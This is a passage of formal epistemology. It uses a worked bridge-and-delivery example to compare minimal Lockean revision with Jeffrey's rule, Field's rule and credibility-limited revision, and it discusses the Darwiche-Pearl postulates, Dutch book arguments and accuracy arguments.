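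Jeffrey had proposed to get the same result with relevance quotients, which divide the new probability by the old one. One problem is that applying a quotient to a different starting probability can give a result above 1. A quotient of 1.6 takes ψ from 0.5 to 0.8, but it would take ψ from 0.7 to 1.12. In a 2021 postscript to Jeffrey's "Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability", Wagner reports that Jeffrey's section on successive updating contained a subtle error about these quotients, and that Jeffrey found the right remedy but never discussed the matter in print.

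Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, rejects this defence, arguing that Lange saves Jeffrey's rule only by showing that its inputs are of the wrong kind. A proposition that an agent conditions on doesn't depend on what she thought before, whereas a value such as 0.9 reflects both the glance and her earlier opinion. On Cassell's view, the rule is therefore defective either because its inputs don't commute or because they aren't the inputs that should commute.

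But even if Lange and Wagner are right about Jeffrey's rule, their defence does not extend to minimal Lockean revision. When the agent hears ψ first, the odds on ψ go from 1 to 4, a Bayes factor of 4. When she hears ψ second, they go from 0.32/0.68 to 4, a factor of 8.5. She treats her colleague's report as more than twice as strong in the second case, though he may use the same words and be just as reliable. This happens only because the other report had made ψ less probable and the rule still raises its probability to 0.8. So the order dependence comes from fixing the new probability at λ, and an agent who fixed each report's Bayes factor instead would avoid it.

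### Taking back a mistake

Suppose the colleague who reported the missed delivery was wrong. An agent who conditioned on ψ can't correct her beliefs by conditioning on not-ψ or by Jeffrey's rule, because both use her probabilities given not-ψ, which she no longer has.

Minimal Lockean revision leaves her a way back, since it never lowers a world's probability to 0. With λ at 0.8, a single revision leaves every world with more than a fifth of its previous probability. The original bridge agent had probabilities of 0.624, 0.176, 0.192 and 0.008 after revising by ψ. If she now revises by not-ψ, she multiplies the last two by 4 and the first two by 1/4:

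| World | Prior | After ψ | After ψ, then not-ψ | After not-ψ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ and ψ | 0.39 | 0.624 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| ψ and not-φ | 0.11 | 0.176 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| φ and not-ψ | 0.48 | 0.192 | 0.768 | 0.768 |
| neither | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

Her probabilities are now the same as if she had heard only that no delivery was missed, and never the mistaken report. She believes, with probability 0.924, that the bridge opens on time. Only the last value counts when two revisions concern the same proposition, which is the same feature that drew the complaint about Jeffrey's rule.

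This is a disadvantage when reports agree, because once she believes ψ, hearing it again changes nothing. For example, three colleagues might independently report a missed delivery (ψ), each of them right four times out of five. If she conditioned on the fact that they said so, her probability for ψ would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, then to about 0.94 and 0.985, and a denial from an equally reliable fourth colleague would only bring it back to 0.94. Under minimal Lockean revision, the first report raises it to 0.8, the next two leave it there, and the denial lowers it to 0.2, so she ends up believing the fourth colleague over the other three. She reverses her belief too easily because her probabilities don't reflect how much evidence she had for ψ.

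She also cannot withdraw ψ when she learns that her source was bad. Suppose she finds out that the first colleague was talking about a different bridge. Before raising ψ to 0.8, she regarded such a mix-up as independent of whether a delivery was missed. Rigidity preserves that independence, so learning of the mix-up leaves ψ at 0.8, when it should return to 0.5. An agent who had conditioned on ψ could not withdraw it either, because she would remain certain of it.

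This is a case of a dilemma that Weisberg poses for both kinds of conditioning. In his example, you see what looks like a red jelly bean and then notice that the lights are tinted red. Whichever experience comes first, you should end up no more confident that the bean is red than you were at the start. If you always respond to the look of the bean in the same way, your beliefs about the lighting cannot weaken its effect. If you let your response depend on those beliefs, the order of the two experiences makes a difference. Weisberg concludes that neither rule can make order irrelevant while also letting background beliefs properly affect what experience supports. Every rule in this family therefore has part of the bridge agent's trouble, but not every rule loses count of agreeing reports.

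### The Darwiche-Pearl postulates

The AGM postulates say little about a second revision, because they mainly relate one set of beliefs to the next. In 1997 the computer scientists Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates for an agent who learns ψ and then χ:

1. If χ entails ψ, she ends with the same beliefs as if she had learned only χ.
2. If χ contradicts ψ, she again ends with the same beliefs as if she had learned only χ.
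3. If learning χ alone would lead her to believe ψ, she also believes ψ after learning ψ and then χ.
4. If learning χ alone would not lead her to believe not-ψ, learning ψ and then χ does not lead her to believe it either.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea behind the four postulates is that revising by ψ should preserve the plausibility ordering among the ψ-worlds and the ordering among the other worlds, changing only the position of one group relative to the other. None of the postulates requires the result to be the same whatever the order in which information arrives. The case of the missed delivery and the full working day violates none of them, since neither report entails or contradicts the other, and χ alone would have left ψ at 0.32.

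Minimal Lockean revision fits the underlying idea well, because rigidity preserves even the ratios within each group. It always satisfies the third and fourth postulates. To see why it satisfies the third, suppose she did not already believe ψ (if she did, learning it changes nothing). Revising by ψ multiplies the probabilities of the ψ-worlds by more than 1 and those of the other worlds by less than 1, so it raises the probability of ψ given χ and given not-χ. If she still has to revise by χ, ψ ends up at least as probable as it would have been after revising by χ alone. If she already believes χ by then, she doesn't revise again, and the probability of ψ stays at λ.

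The same comparison proves the fourth postulate, except when she believed χ at first and stopped believing it on learning ψ. In that case, if she did not believe not-ψ at the start, χ still has a probability above 1 − λ after the first revision. Restoring χ to λ therefore multiplies each world's probability by less than λ/(1 − λ). The first revision left not-ψ at 1 − λ, so its probability stays below λ after the second.

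The first postulate can fail. Take an agent who thinks that a missed delivery could have been steel or cement. She first hears that a delivery was missed, and then that the steel was missed:

| Possibility | Prior | "A delivery was missed" | Then "the steel was missed" | "The steel was missed" alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| steel missed, opens on time | 0.079 | 0.316 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| steel missed, opens late | 0.021 | 0.084 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
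| cement missed, opens late | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.133 | 0.022 |
| nothing missed, opens on time | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.067 | 0.178 |
| Probability of opening on time | 0.879 | 0.516 | 0.699 | 0.810 |

If she hears only about the steel, she still believes that the bridge opens on time. If she hears the vaguer report first and then the news about the steel, she ends up without that belief, even though the news about the steel contains everything in the vaguer report. Both routes give the two steel worlds the same probabilities but divide the remaining 0.2 differently, and a threshold belief can depend on that division. An agent whose beliefs depended only on the ordering of worlds would ignore it.

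The second postulate can fail when the correction is something she believed all along. The original bridge agent gives "φ or ψ" a probability of 0.98. Someone tells her that no delivery was missed and that the bridge still opens late, which means that "φ or ψ" is false. She raises the probability that it is false from 0.02 to 0.8. Someone else then says that the first report was false, which brings "φ or ψ" back up only to 0.8 and φ only to 0.71. The correction alone would have changed nothing, and she would still believe φ. So she recovers fully from a mistaken report when she had no belief about the matter beforehand, but may not when she had one.

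### Accepting only what keeps beliefs closed

Flaminio and colleagues prove that the first postulate holds if the agent's beliefs are closed under logic after she comes to believe ψ. For versions of the other postulates, they use their rule that lets her refuse information. This rule is a form of credibility-limited revision, in which the agent accepts only what is in a set of credible propositions. The set can represent what she is prepared to take seriously. In a related proposal by David Makinson, she refuses whatever is inconsistent with certain core beliefs.

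For Flaminio and colleagues, what she does not already believe is credible only if accepting it would leave her beliefs closed, which at λ = 0.8 means that each of its worlds has more than a quarter of its probability. They find that, if her beliefs are closed to begin with, this version satisfies adapted forms of all four postulates:

| Postulate | Holds for the credibility-limited version if |
|---|---|
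| 1 (χ entails ψ) | χ is credible |
| 2 (χ contradicts ψ) | χ is credible and she did not already believe it |
| 3 (χ alone would lead her to believe ψ) | ψ and χ are credible and she did not already believe χ |
| 4 (χ alone would not lead her to believe not-ψ) | ψ and χ are credible and she did not already believe χ |

Here "credible" and "already" refer to her state before either report. She always either believes the new information or keeps her old beliefs unchanged, and her beliefs are always consistent. Of the basic AGM postulates, Closure, Inclusion, Consistency and Extensionality hold.

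These results are less impressive than they look. When she accepts a proposition that she did not already believe, she ends up believing only that proposition and its consequences. Under the stated conditions, χ alone would lead her to believe ψ exactly when χ entails ψ, so the third postulate adds nothing to the first. In a 2026 paper, Flaminio and colleagues themselves call the condition for closure "very drastic" and describe satisfying the original postulates with probabilities as "a real challenge".

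The condition that she did not already believe χ also hides a serious problem. Suppose the bridge agent receives a false report that no delivery was missed and the bridge opens late. The report is true in only one world, so she accepts it, although she had given it a probability of 0.02. She then hears that the report was false. Its negation is true in three worlds, and the least probable of these has only 11 per cent of the negation's probability. She needs more than 25 per cent to accept the negation, so she rejects it and goes on believing the false report. She could still correct her mistake if someone told her that the bridge opens on time, because the two φ-worlds are about equally probable. But she can no longer accept a plain denial, and being able to do so was the main advantage of keeping every world possible.

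### The refused delivery

The agent also refuses the original news about the bridge, because the world where a delivery was missed and the bridge opens late has only 0.22 of ψ's probability, and it needs more than 0.25. She keeps both φ and closure only because she does not learn what her colleague told her.

She isn't refusing the report because it is too improbable or because it comes from a known liar, either of which could be a good reason. She thought a missed delivery as likely as not, and she would refuse the report whoever made it. Confirmation from ten more colleagues would make no difference, because each refusal leaves her probabilities unchanged. In the example with the full working day, she would refuse both reports, because each is true in a world that has only a fifth of the report's probability. The order of the reports then no longer matters, but only because she learns nothing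 from either of them.

Raising her threshold above about 0.82 would lower the required share below 0.22, so she would accept the report. She could raise it as far as 0.87 without changing her initial beliefs. Oddly, then, an agent who demands more before believing anything can accept a report that a less demanding agent with the same probabilities and initial beliefs rejects. Even with her original threshold, she would accept the report if she were considering only whether a delivery was missed, because ψ would then be a single world.

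Acceptance has a drawback too. At a threshold of 0.83 she would lose φ, along with any beliefs that have nothing to do with deliveries. When a further report arrives that she doesn't already believe, she either ignores it or replaces ψ with it. She never accumulates beliefs from separate reports, however many arrive, and can come to believe two new things at once only if she hears them as a single conjunction. For a rule of repeated revision, this is a worse failing than the occasional refusal.

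Flaminio and colleagues could reply that they designed the restriction to keep the agent within the class of probability functions whose threshold beliefs are closed. But she could stay in that class without ignoring the report altogether. By Jeffrey's rule, she could raise the probability of ψ from 0.5 to 0.79 and keep exactly the beliefs she started with, so they would still be closed. This would resemble improvement, an operation described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and due to Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez (one of Flaminio's co-authors), which makes a proposition more plausible without yet making it a belief. The change would not get ψ accepted the next time, since no Jeffrey shift by ψ changes the share of 0.22, but the agent would at least bet differently on whether a delivery was missed.

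## When should an agent stop at the threshold instead of conditioning?

Whether the bridge agent should stop at 0.8 depends on how she learned that a delivery was missed. She may have seen the gap in the delivery log, or have only a colleague's word for it. The standard arguments for conditioning fit the first case much better.

### Betting against an agent who does not condition

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers individually fair but that together lose her money whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved that an agent is safe from Dutch books at a given time exactly when her degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. David Lewis extended the argument to changes of belief over time, and Skyrms (1993) sets out the bets in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*

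Suppose the bridge agent will look at the log tomorrow, and that the log is never wrong. She plans to use minimal Lockean revision, so if a delivery was missed she will put ψ at 0.8 and φ, "the bridge opens on time", at 0.816. Her probability for a late opening will then be 0.184, but her present probability for a late opening given ψ is 0.22. A bettor who knows her plan sells her three bets today, at prices she considers fair:

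- £1,000 if a delivery was missed and the bridge opens late, for £110
- £220 if no delivery was missed, for £110
- £36 if a delivery was missed, for £18

If the log shows a missed delivery, he comes back and pays her £184 for a bet that gives him £1,000 if the bridge opens late.

| | A delivery was missed | No delivery was missed |
|---|---|---|
| She pays for today's bets | −£238 | −£238 |
| She collects on whether a delivery was missed | +£36 | +£220 |
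| She sells the bet on a late opening | +£184 | 0 |
| Total | −£18 | −£18 |

If a delivery was missed and the bridge opens late, she wins £1,000 on one bet and owes £1,000 on another, so the total stays the same. She would lose more on ψ itself. After seeing the gap in the log, she would still sell a £1,000 bet on a missed delivery for £800, and a similar set of bets would cost her £100.

Skyrms, in *Coherence*, follows Frank Ramsey in treating the bettor as a way to dramatize the agent's underlying fault, which is that she has two prices for one bet. Today she values a £1,000 bet on a late opening, called off if no delivery was missed, at £220. Waiting for the log and betting only if it shows a gap amounts to the same bet, but under her plan she would value it at £184. If she conditions, the two prices agree. Nobody can then make a Dutch book against her, because any payoff a bettor could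 get from her by waiting is one he could also get by betting only today.

Patrick Maher objected that she would see the loss coming and refuse to bet. Skyrms replies that refusing today doesn't help her. If the log shows a gap, the bettor will still offer £184 for a bet that she now thinks would be worth £220, and by then she will consider his offer fair. She has a 0.5 chance of an expected £36 loss, so her overall expected loss is £18, exactly what she loses by accepting today's bets. The bettor also has a motive to come back, because if he shares her prior and conditions, he expects to gain £36 from the purchase.

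### Expecting to be accurate

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, defend conditioning without appealing to bets. They prove that conditioning is the response to evidence that an agent should expect to give the best epistemic results.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* gives a version of the result. It requires a measure of inaccuracy on which an agent always expects her own probabilities to do better than any others. Let I(Q, w) be the inaccuracy of a probability function Q in world w. Before opening the log, the agent considers which Q to adopt if it shows a missed delivery. Only the ψ-worlds matter for this choice, so she weighs the inaccuracy of Q in each of them by its prior probability:

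sum over ψ-worlds of P(w) · I(Q, w) = P(ψ) · (sum over ψ-worlds of P(w|ψ) · I(Q, w)).

The sum in brackets is the inaccuracy that someone with the conditioned probabilities would expect Q to have. The requirement on the measure ensures that this sum is smallest when Q is the conditioned function.

Suppose the penalty for a probability is its squared distance from 1 if the proposition is true and from 0 if it is false. Given a missed delivery, the agent expects a penalty of 0.1716 if she puts φ at 0.78 and a slightly higher one, 0.1729, if she puts it at 0.816. But she also incurs a penalty of 0.04 for leaving ψ at 0.8, which she could avoid by becoming certain of ψ.

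### What if the log can be wrong?

Both arguments assume that she will become certain of ψ only if ψ is true. Rescorla points out in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization* that people can be certain of falsehoods, and that this causes trouble for both arguments. The accuracy argument also requires the agent to be sure in advance that whatever she becomes certain of will be true, a result he credits to Schoenfield.

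The bettor can lose if the log shows a gap although every delivery arrived. The agent then wins £220 on the bet that no delivery was missed and receives £184 from the returning bettor. If the bridge opens on time, she is £166 ahead. To be sure of winning, the bettor would have to make today's bets about what the log shows. The argument would then support conditioning on the log entry, not on ψ.

Certainty is also not enough to make conditioning right, as in Jeffrey's example of the lime and mint jelly beans. Rescorla therefore requires that the new certainty be the source of all the other changes in belief.

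If the agent sees a log entry that she cannot seriously doubt and learns nothing else from it, her probability for φ should be only 0.78. R gives φ a probability of 0.816, but 0.192 of that comes from the world where no delivery was missed and the bridge opens on time. She could keep believing φ only by counting that world, which the entry rules out.

### The case for Jeffrey's rule

She has no such certainty when she has only a colleague's word. Skyrms accepts this limit on Lewis's proof, which he says "takes place within the structure of a very special epistemic model". In that model, one of finitely many possible observations occurs, and the agent gave each a positive prior probability.

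Jeffrey thought his rule needed little defence, because it is equivalent to rigidity. He denied that minimum-change principles justify either his rule or conditioning. In his view, if his rule makes the smallest change on some measure, that shows only that the measure is reasonable.

But there are Dutch book arguments for rigidity. In *Is There a Dutch Book Argument for Probability Kinematics?*, Armendt considers an agent whose rule changes her conditional probabilities in a way that a bettor can foresee. Equal additions, the rule that minimises squared distance, would change the bridge agent's conditional probabilities in this way. If she knows that she will raise ψ to 0.8 tomorrow, she can foresee that her probability for φ given ψ will fall from 0.78 to 0.675. A bettor can then sell her a £1,000 bet on φ for £780 today, with a refund if no delivery was missed, and buy it back on the same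 terms tomorrow for £675. She loses £105 if a delivery was missed and nothing otherwise. He also sells her, for £26.25, a bet that pays £52.50 if a delivery was missed. She then loses £78.75 in total if one was missed and £26.25 if not.

The bettor has a harder task if the agent doesn't know whether her probability for ψ will rise or fall. Equal additions lower the probability of φ given ψ when the probability of ψ rises, and raise it when the probability of ψ falls. He therefore has to make today's bet conditional both on ψ and on her becoming more confident of ψ. This works only if, given ψ, φ is independent of her future confidence in ψ. Armendt thinks this is true of most propositions. For example, if a coin is fair, the chance of heads on the tenth toss is 1/2 however much you doubted its fairness after the ninth. But the condition fails for propositions about the agent's own beliefs,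 or about things correlated with them. For these, she can depart from Jeffrey's rule without exposing herself to a Dutch book.

Skyrms gives a different argument, which adds a later observation that removes the uncertainty. In his example, someone looks at a jelly bean in dim light and then hears its true colour. In the bridge agent's case, a colleague speaks today and she opens an infallible log tomorrow. Skyrms requires her final probabilities to depend only on her original ones and on what the log shows, so the colleague's remark has no lasting effect. If the log shows a missed delivery, coherence requires her to condition on ψ, and she must reach the same final probabilities whether she starts from her original ones or from those she had after the remark. Her probability for φ given ψ must therefore be the same before and after the remark. The same holds for not-ψ, and the two conditions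 together are rigidity.

These arguments support minimal Lockean revision whenever it changes anything, because it is then a Jeffrey shift. But they would support a shift to 0.6 or 0.95 equally well.

### When rigidity fails

Skyrms's requirement is reasonable only if the remark bears on φ through ψ alone, and often it doesn't. The colleague might sound alarmed, which might suggest that this delivery was an important one. The agent would then have reason to lower her probability for φ given ψ. At a threshold of 0.8, she can't lower it much without giving up her belief in φ. If she puts ψ at 0.8 and leaves her probability for φ given ¬ψ at 0.96, she keeps the belief only if her probability for φ given ψ, which started at 0.78, is at least 0.76.

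Rigidity can also fail when the agent doubts the source. Weisberg argued that an agent who uses Jeffrey's rule cannot properly withdraw her confidence when she learns that the conditions of observation were bad. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* answers that his example applies the rule to the wrong set of alternatives. Suppose she sees a tablecloth that looks green. Before she looked, odd lighting was no evidence about its colour. Afterwards, it would be evidence against green, because it would take away her reason for thinking it green. Her probabilities for odd lighting given green and given not-green must therefore have changed. She needs a finer set of alternatives that also covers the lighting, the state of her eyes and perhaps whether she is dreaming.

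This answer defends Jeffrey's rule but weakens the case for using it. Jeffrey objected to conditioning because nobody can state the proposition that captures what she saw or heard. If his own rule requires an agent to list every circumstance that could affect the value of her evidence, it may be no easier to follow. Gallow responds to Weisberg's problem differently in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*. He argues that neither conditioning nor Jeffrey's rule provides any guidance on evidence whose significance depends on background theory, and he proposes a new updating rule for such evidence.

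### Where does 0.8 come from?

Even if rigidity holds, it doesn't determine the new probability of ψ. Flaminio and colleagues set that probability at λ, the threshold in their definition of belief, regardless of how good the evidence is.

One can work out what strength of evidence would justify the shift. The Bayes factor (new odds over old) has to be

(λ/(1 − λ)) · (P(not-ψ)/P(ψ)).

With λ at 0.8, this is 4 · P(not-ψ)/P(ψ):

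| Prior for ψ | Strength of evidence that would justify a shift to 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 396 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 36 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 to 1 |
| 0.79 | 1.06 to 1 |

So the less plausible the agent finds a claim, the more weight she gives to the word of whoever makes it. If a colleague says something she thought had a 1 per cent chance of being true, she responds as though he were 396 times more likely to say it if it were true than if it were false. If she already thought it 79 per cent likely, she gives his word almost no weight.

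The threshold itself causes a similar problem. Two agents may have the same prior of 0.5 for ψ, hear the same remark and trust the speaker equally. If one requires a probability of 0.8 for belief and the other 0.95, they will end up with different probabilities for ψ and bet differently on the delivery, although they disagree only about how confident one must be to count as believing something. An agent who raises her threshold when more is at stake, to be more careful about what she believes, perversely becomes more confident of whatever she hears.

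She can also lose money this way. Skyrms reports that Michael Goldstein and Bas van Fraassen showed that coherence requires an agent's present probability to equal the average of her possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Suppose she gives ψ a probability of 0.1 and is about to ask a colleague whether a delivery was missed. If he says yes, minimal Lockean revision raises ψ to 0.8. If he says no, ψ stays at 0.1, since she already believed not-ψ. Because her probability can only stay the same or rise, the average is above 0.1 if she thinks he might say yes.

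A bettor can therefore buy a bet from her for £100 before she asks, which pays £1,000 if ψ is true, and sell it back afterwards for either £800 or £100. He cannot lose, and a side bet on the colleague's answer would give him a profit in both cases. The original bridge agent, with ψ at 0.5, would move to 0.8 or 0.2, so she is safe from this scheme only if she thinks the two answers equally likely.

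### Taking the strength of evidence as the input

In 1978 Hartry Field proposed a version of Jeffrey's rule that avoids this objection. Each experience comes with a number β, which measures how strongly it favours ψ, and the agent multiplies her odds on ψ by β. Her new probability is

Q(ψ) = β · P(ψ) / (β · P(ψ) + P(not-ψ)).

She then keeps her old conditional probabilities, as before. If β is 4, this gives the same result as minimal Lockean revision for the original bridge agent, but not for agents who start with a different probability for ψ. The table leaves the probability of φ at 0.78 given ψ and at 0.96 given not-ψ:

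| Prior for ψ | ψ by Field's rule | φ by Field's rule | ψ under R | φ under R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.308 | 0.905 | 0.8 | 0.816 |
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.816 | 0.8 | 0.816 |
| 0.79 | 0.938 | 0.791 | 0.8 | 0.816 |

An agent who starts at 0.1 finds a missed delivery more likely than before but does not believe there was one, which seems right for evidence of this strength. An agent who starts at 0.79 becomes confident enough of the missed delivery to give up φ. Minimal Lockean revision gives all three agents the same final credence.

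Field's rule has its own difficulty with repetition, which Daniel Garber raised in 1980. Suppose a glimpse of a tablecloth in a dim room raises your probability that it is green from 0.2 to 0.4, which is a β of 8/3. If you glance again and have the same experience, the rule raises your probability to 0.64. A third glance raises it to 0.83 and a fourth to 0.93, although you have learned nothing since the first.

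Wagner answers that the later glances teach you nothing new, so their β is 1. This gives the right result, but β now depends on what you have already seen as well as on the experience. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* argues that your present probabilities may not contain that information. A probability of 0.4 for green could come from an identical glimpse, a different one, or none. The same experience should also affect people differently if they have different beliefs about the lighting. If you think the light is green, something's looking green should hardly raise your probability that it is green. The post concludes that, if experience gives no certainties, old probabilities and a new experience probably do not determine what the new probabilities should be.

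The bridge agent's difficulty is deciding how much weight to give a second colleague's report. She should multiply her odds by 4 a second time if he checked for himself, but not if both colleagues heard the story from the same driver. Under minimal Lockean revision, she ignores his report in both cases. With Field's rule, she can treat the two cases differently if she can judge how much new evidence each report contains.

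### A decision to believe

A defender of minimal Lockean revision can reply that all this misunderstands what ψ is. In the AGM tradition, it is already settled, on whatever grounds, that the agent should believe the new information ψ, and the theory describes how she should make room for it. The only instruction is to believe ψ, which for a threshold agent means giving ψ a probability of at least λ. The value λ then comes from the definition of belief because the instruction is about belief.

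This answers the objection that the rule mismeasures evidence, since the rule no longer measures evidence. But then it is unclear why her probabilities should change. If the site manager tells her to plan as if a delivery was missed, she can do so without becoming willing to pay £800 for a bet that pays £1,000 if it was. Cohen's notion of acceptance, which is using a proposition as a premise without necessarily believing it, describes her position better.

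The instruction may carry some authority, because the manager knows more than she does. Suppose he shares her threshold and tells her only that he believes ψ. She would adopt his probability for ψ if she knew it, and she thinks that it bears on φ only through ψ. She now knows that his probability is at least 0.8. If she thinks every value from 0.8 to 1 is equally likely, her own probability for ψ should be the average, 0.9. Her probability for φ is then 0.798, just below the threshold, so she stops believing φ. Stopping at 0.8 for ψ would be right only if she were sure that his probability was exactly 0.8.

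The reply is more convincing for supposition. An agent might wonder what else she would think if she believed that a delivery was missed, without supposing that one actually was. She should condition on ψ, the claim that a delivery was missed, only if she is supposing that ψ is true. To suppose just that she believes ψ, she has to imagine being confident enough in ψ to believe it, and 0.8 is the lowest confidence that counts as belief. She does not have to bet on the resulting probabilities, so nobody can exploit them.

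### Conditioning on the report

An agent who is not certain that a delivery was missed may well be certain that her colleague said it was. She can then respond to his evidence by conditioning on his statement rather than on the missed delivery itself.

Suppose he is four times likelier to say that a delivery was missed if it is true than if it is false, say with a chance of 0.8 against 0.2. Suppose also that these chances are the same whether or not the bridge opens on time. She multiplies the prior probability of each world by the chance that he would say it there, and divides by the total, which is 0.5:

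| World | Prior | Chance that he says it | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ and ψ | 0.39 | 0.8 | 0.312 | 0.624 |
| ψ and not-φ | 0.11 | 0.8 | 0.088 | 0.176 |
| φ and not-ψ | 0.48 | 0.2 | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| neither | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

These are exactly the probabilities that she has under R, with ψ at 0.8 and φ at 0.816. So she can stop at the threshold and still condition on everything she has learned. But she gets this result only because his reliability happens to match her prior and her threshold. With a different colleague she would end up elsewhere:

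| How much likelier he is to say ψ if it is true | ψ | φ | She believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.667 | 0.840 | φ |
| 4 times | 0.800 | 0.816 | φ and ψ, separately |
| 8 times | 0.889 | 0.800 | φ and ψ, separately |
| 10 times | 0.909 | 0.796 | ψ |

She believes both propositions if the ratio is between 4 and 8. If he is less reliable than that, she should not believe him yet, and if he is more reliable, she should give up φ. Minimal Lockean revision has her believe both propositions however reliable he is.

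The figures also assume that his remark bears on φ only through ψ. In practice, people often mention a missed delivery because it is going to cause trouble. Suppose he is twice as likely to mention one if it will make the bridge late, but that he is still four times likelier overall to report a missed delivery when there was one. Given ψ and his remark, the probability of φ is now

0.39 / (0.39 + 2 · 0.11) = 0.639.

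ψ is still at 0.8, but φ falls to 0.8 · 0.639 + 0.2 · 0.96, or about 0.70, and she gives it up. If he dislikes giving bad news and is twice as likely to mention a missed delivery when it is harmless, φ rises to about 0.89, which is higher than before he spoke. It doesn't take much of a tendency to matter. She loses φ if he is about 12 per cent likelier to mention a missed delivery that will cause a delay than one that won't.

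Conditioning on the report also lets her change her mind about the source. Suppose there was a 10 per cent chance that he would have the wrong bridge in mind, in which case there is a 0.5 chance that he reports a missed delivery, whatever happened at hers. If he has the right bridge in mind, he gives the correct answer five times out of six. Overall, the chance that he reports a missed delivery is still 0.8 if there was one and 0.2 if there wasn't, so his remark again takes ψ to 0.8. But if she then learns that he had the wrong bridge in mind, ψ goes back to 0.5. She could not get this result by applying Jeffrey's rule to ψ and not-ψ alone, because the remark violates rigidity. It lowers the probability that he had the wrong bridge in mind from 0.1 to about 0.06 given ψ, and raises it to 0.25 given not-ψ.

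This method also requires her to have probabilities for what her colleague would say in each world. She may have no such probabilities for a glimpse or a tone of voice that she cannot describe, and Jeffrey's rule was meant for those cases. The requirement is more reasonable for a spoken sentence, because she knows what he said and usually has some idea of how often he is right.

### Can every shift be conditioning in disguise?

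Diaconis and Zabell determined when one can see a change of probabilities as conditioning on some further event. A change from P to Q is of this kind exactly when there is a number B such that, for every proposition A,

Q(A) ≤ B · P(A).

The condition is necessary because conditioning on an event E can multiply a probability by at most 1/P(E). It is also sufficient. If B satisfies the condition, we can add an event E whose chance in each world w is Q(w)/(B · P(w)), which is never more than 1. The prior probability of w and E together is then Q(w)/B. Summing over all worlds gives P(E) = 1/B, so conditioning on E gives w the probability Q(w).

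If there are finitely many worlds and each has positive prior probability, some B always works. For the bridge agent's shift to R, the smallest such B is 1.6, the factor by which the probability of each ψ-world grows. E then has a chance of 1 in each ψ-world and 0.25 in each of the others, the same 4 to 1 ratio as for the colleague. The condition fails if Q gives positive probability to a world that had none under P, since conditioning can't raise a probability from zero. With infinitely many worlds, it also fails if the factors have no upper limit.

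The existence of a suitable E therefore does little to justify a shift, since one also exists for equal additions. To match them, the bridge agent would need a colleague who always reports a missed delivery if it will make the bridge late, and 59 per cent of the time if it won't. If no delivery was missed, he would have to report one anyway 18 per cent of the time when the bridge will open on time, and never when it will open late. An agent who knew this about her colleague should lower φ to 0.74 on hearing his report, and stop believing that the bridge will open on time.
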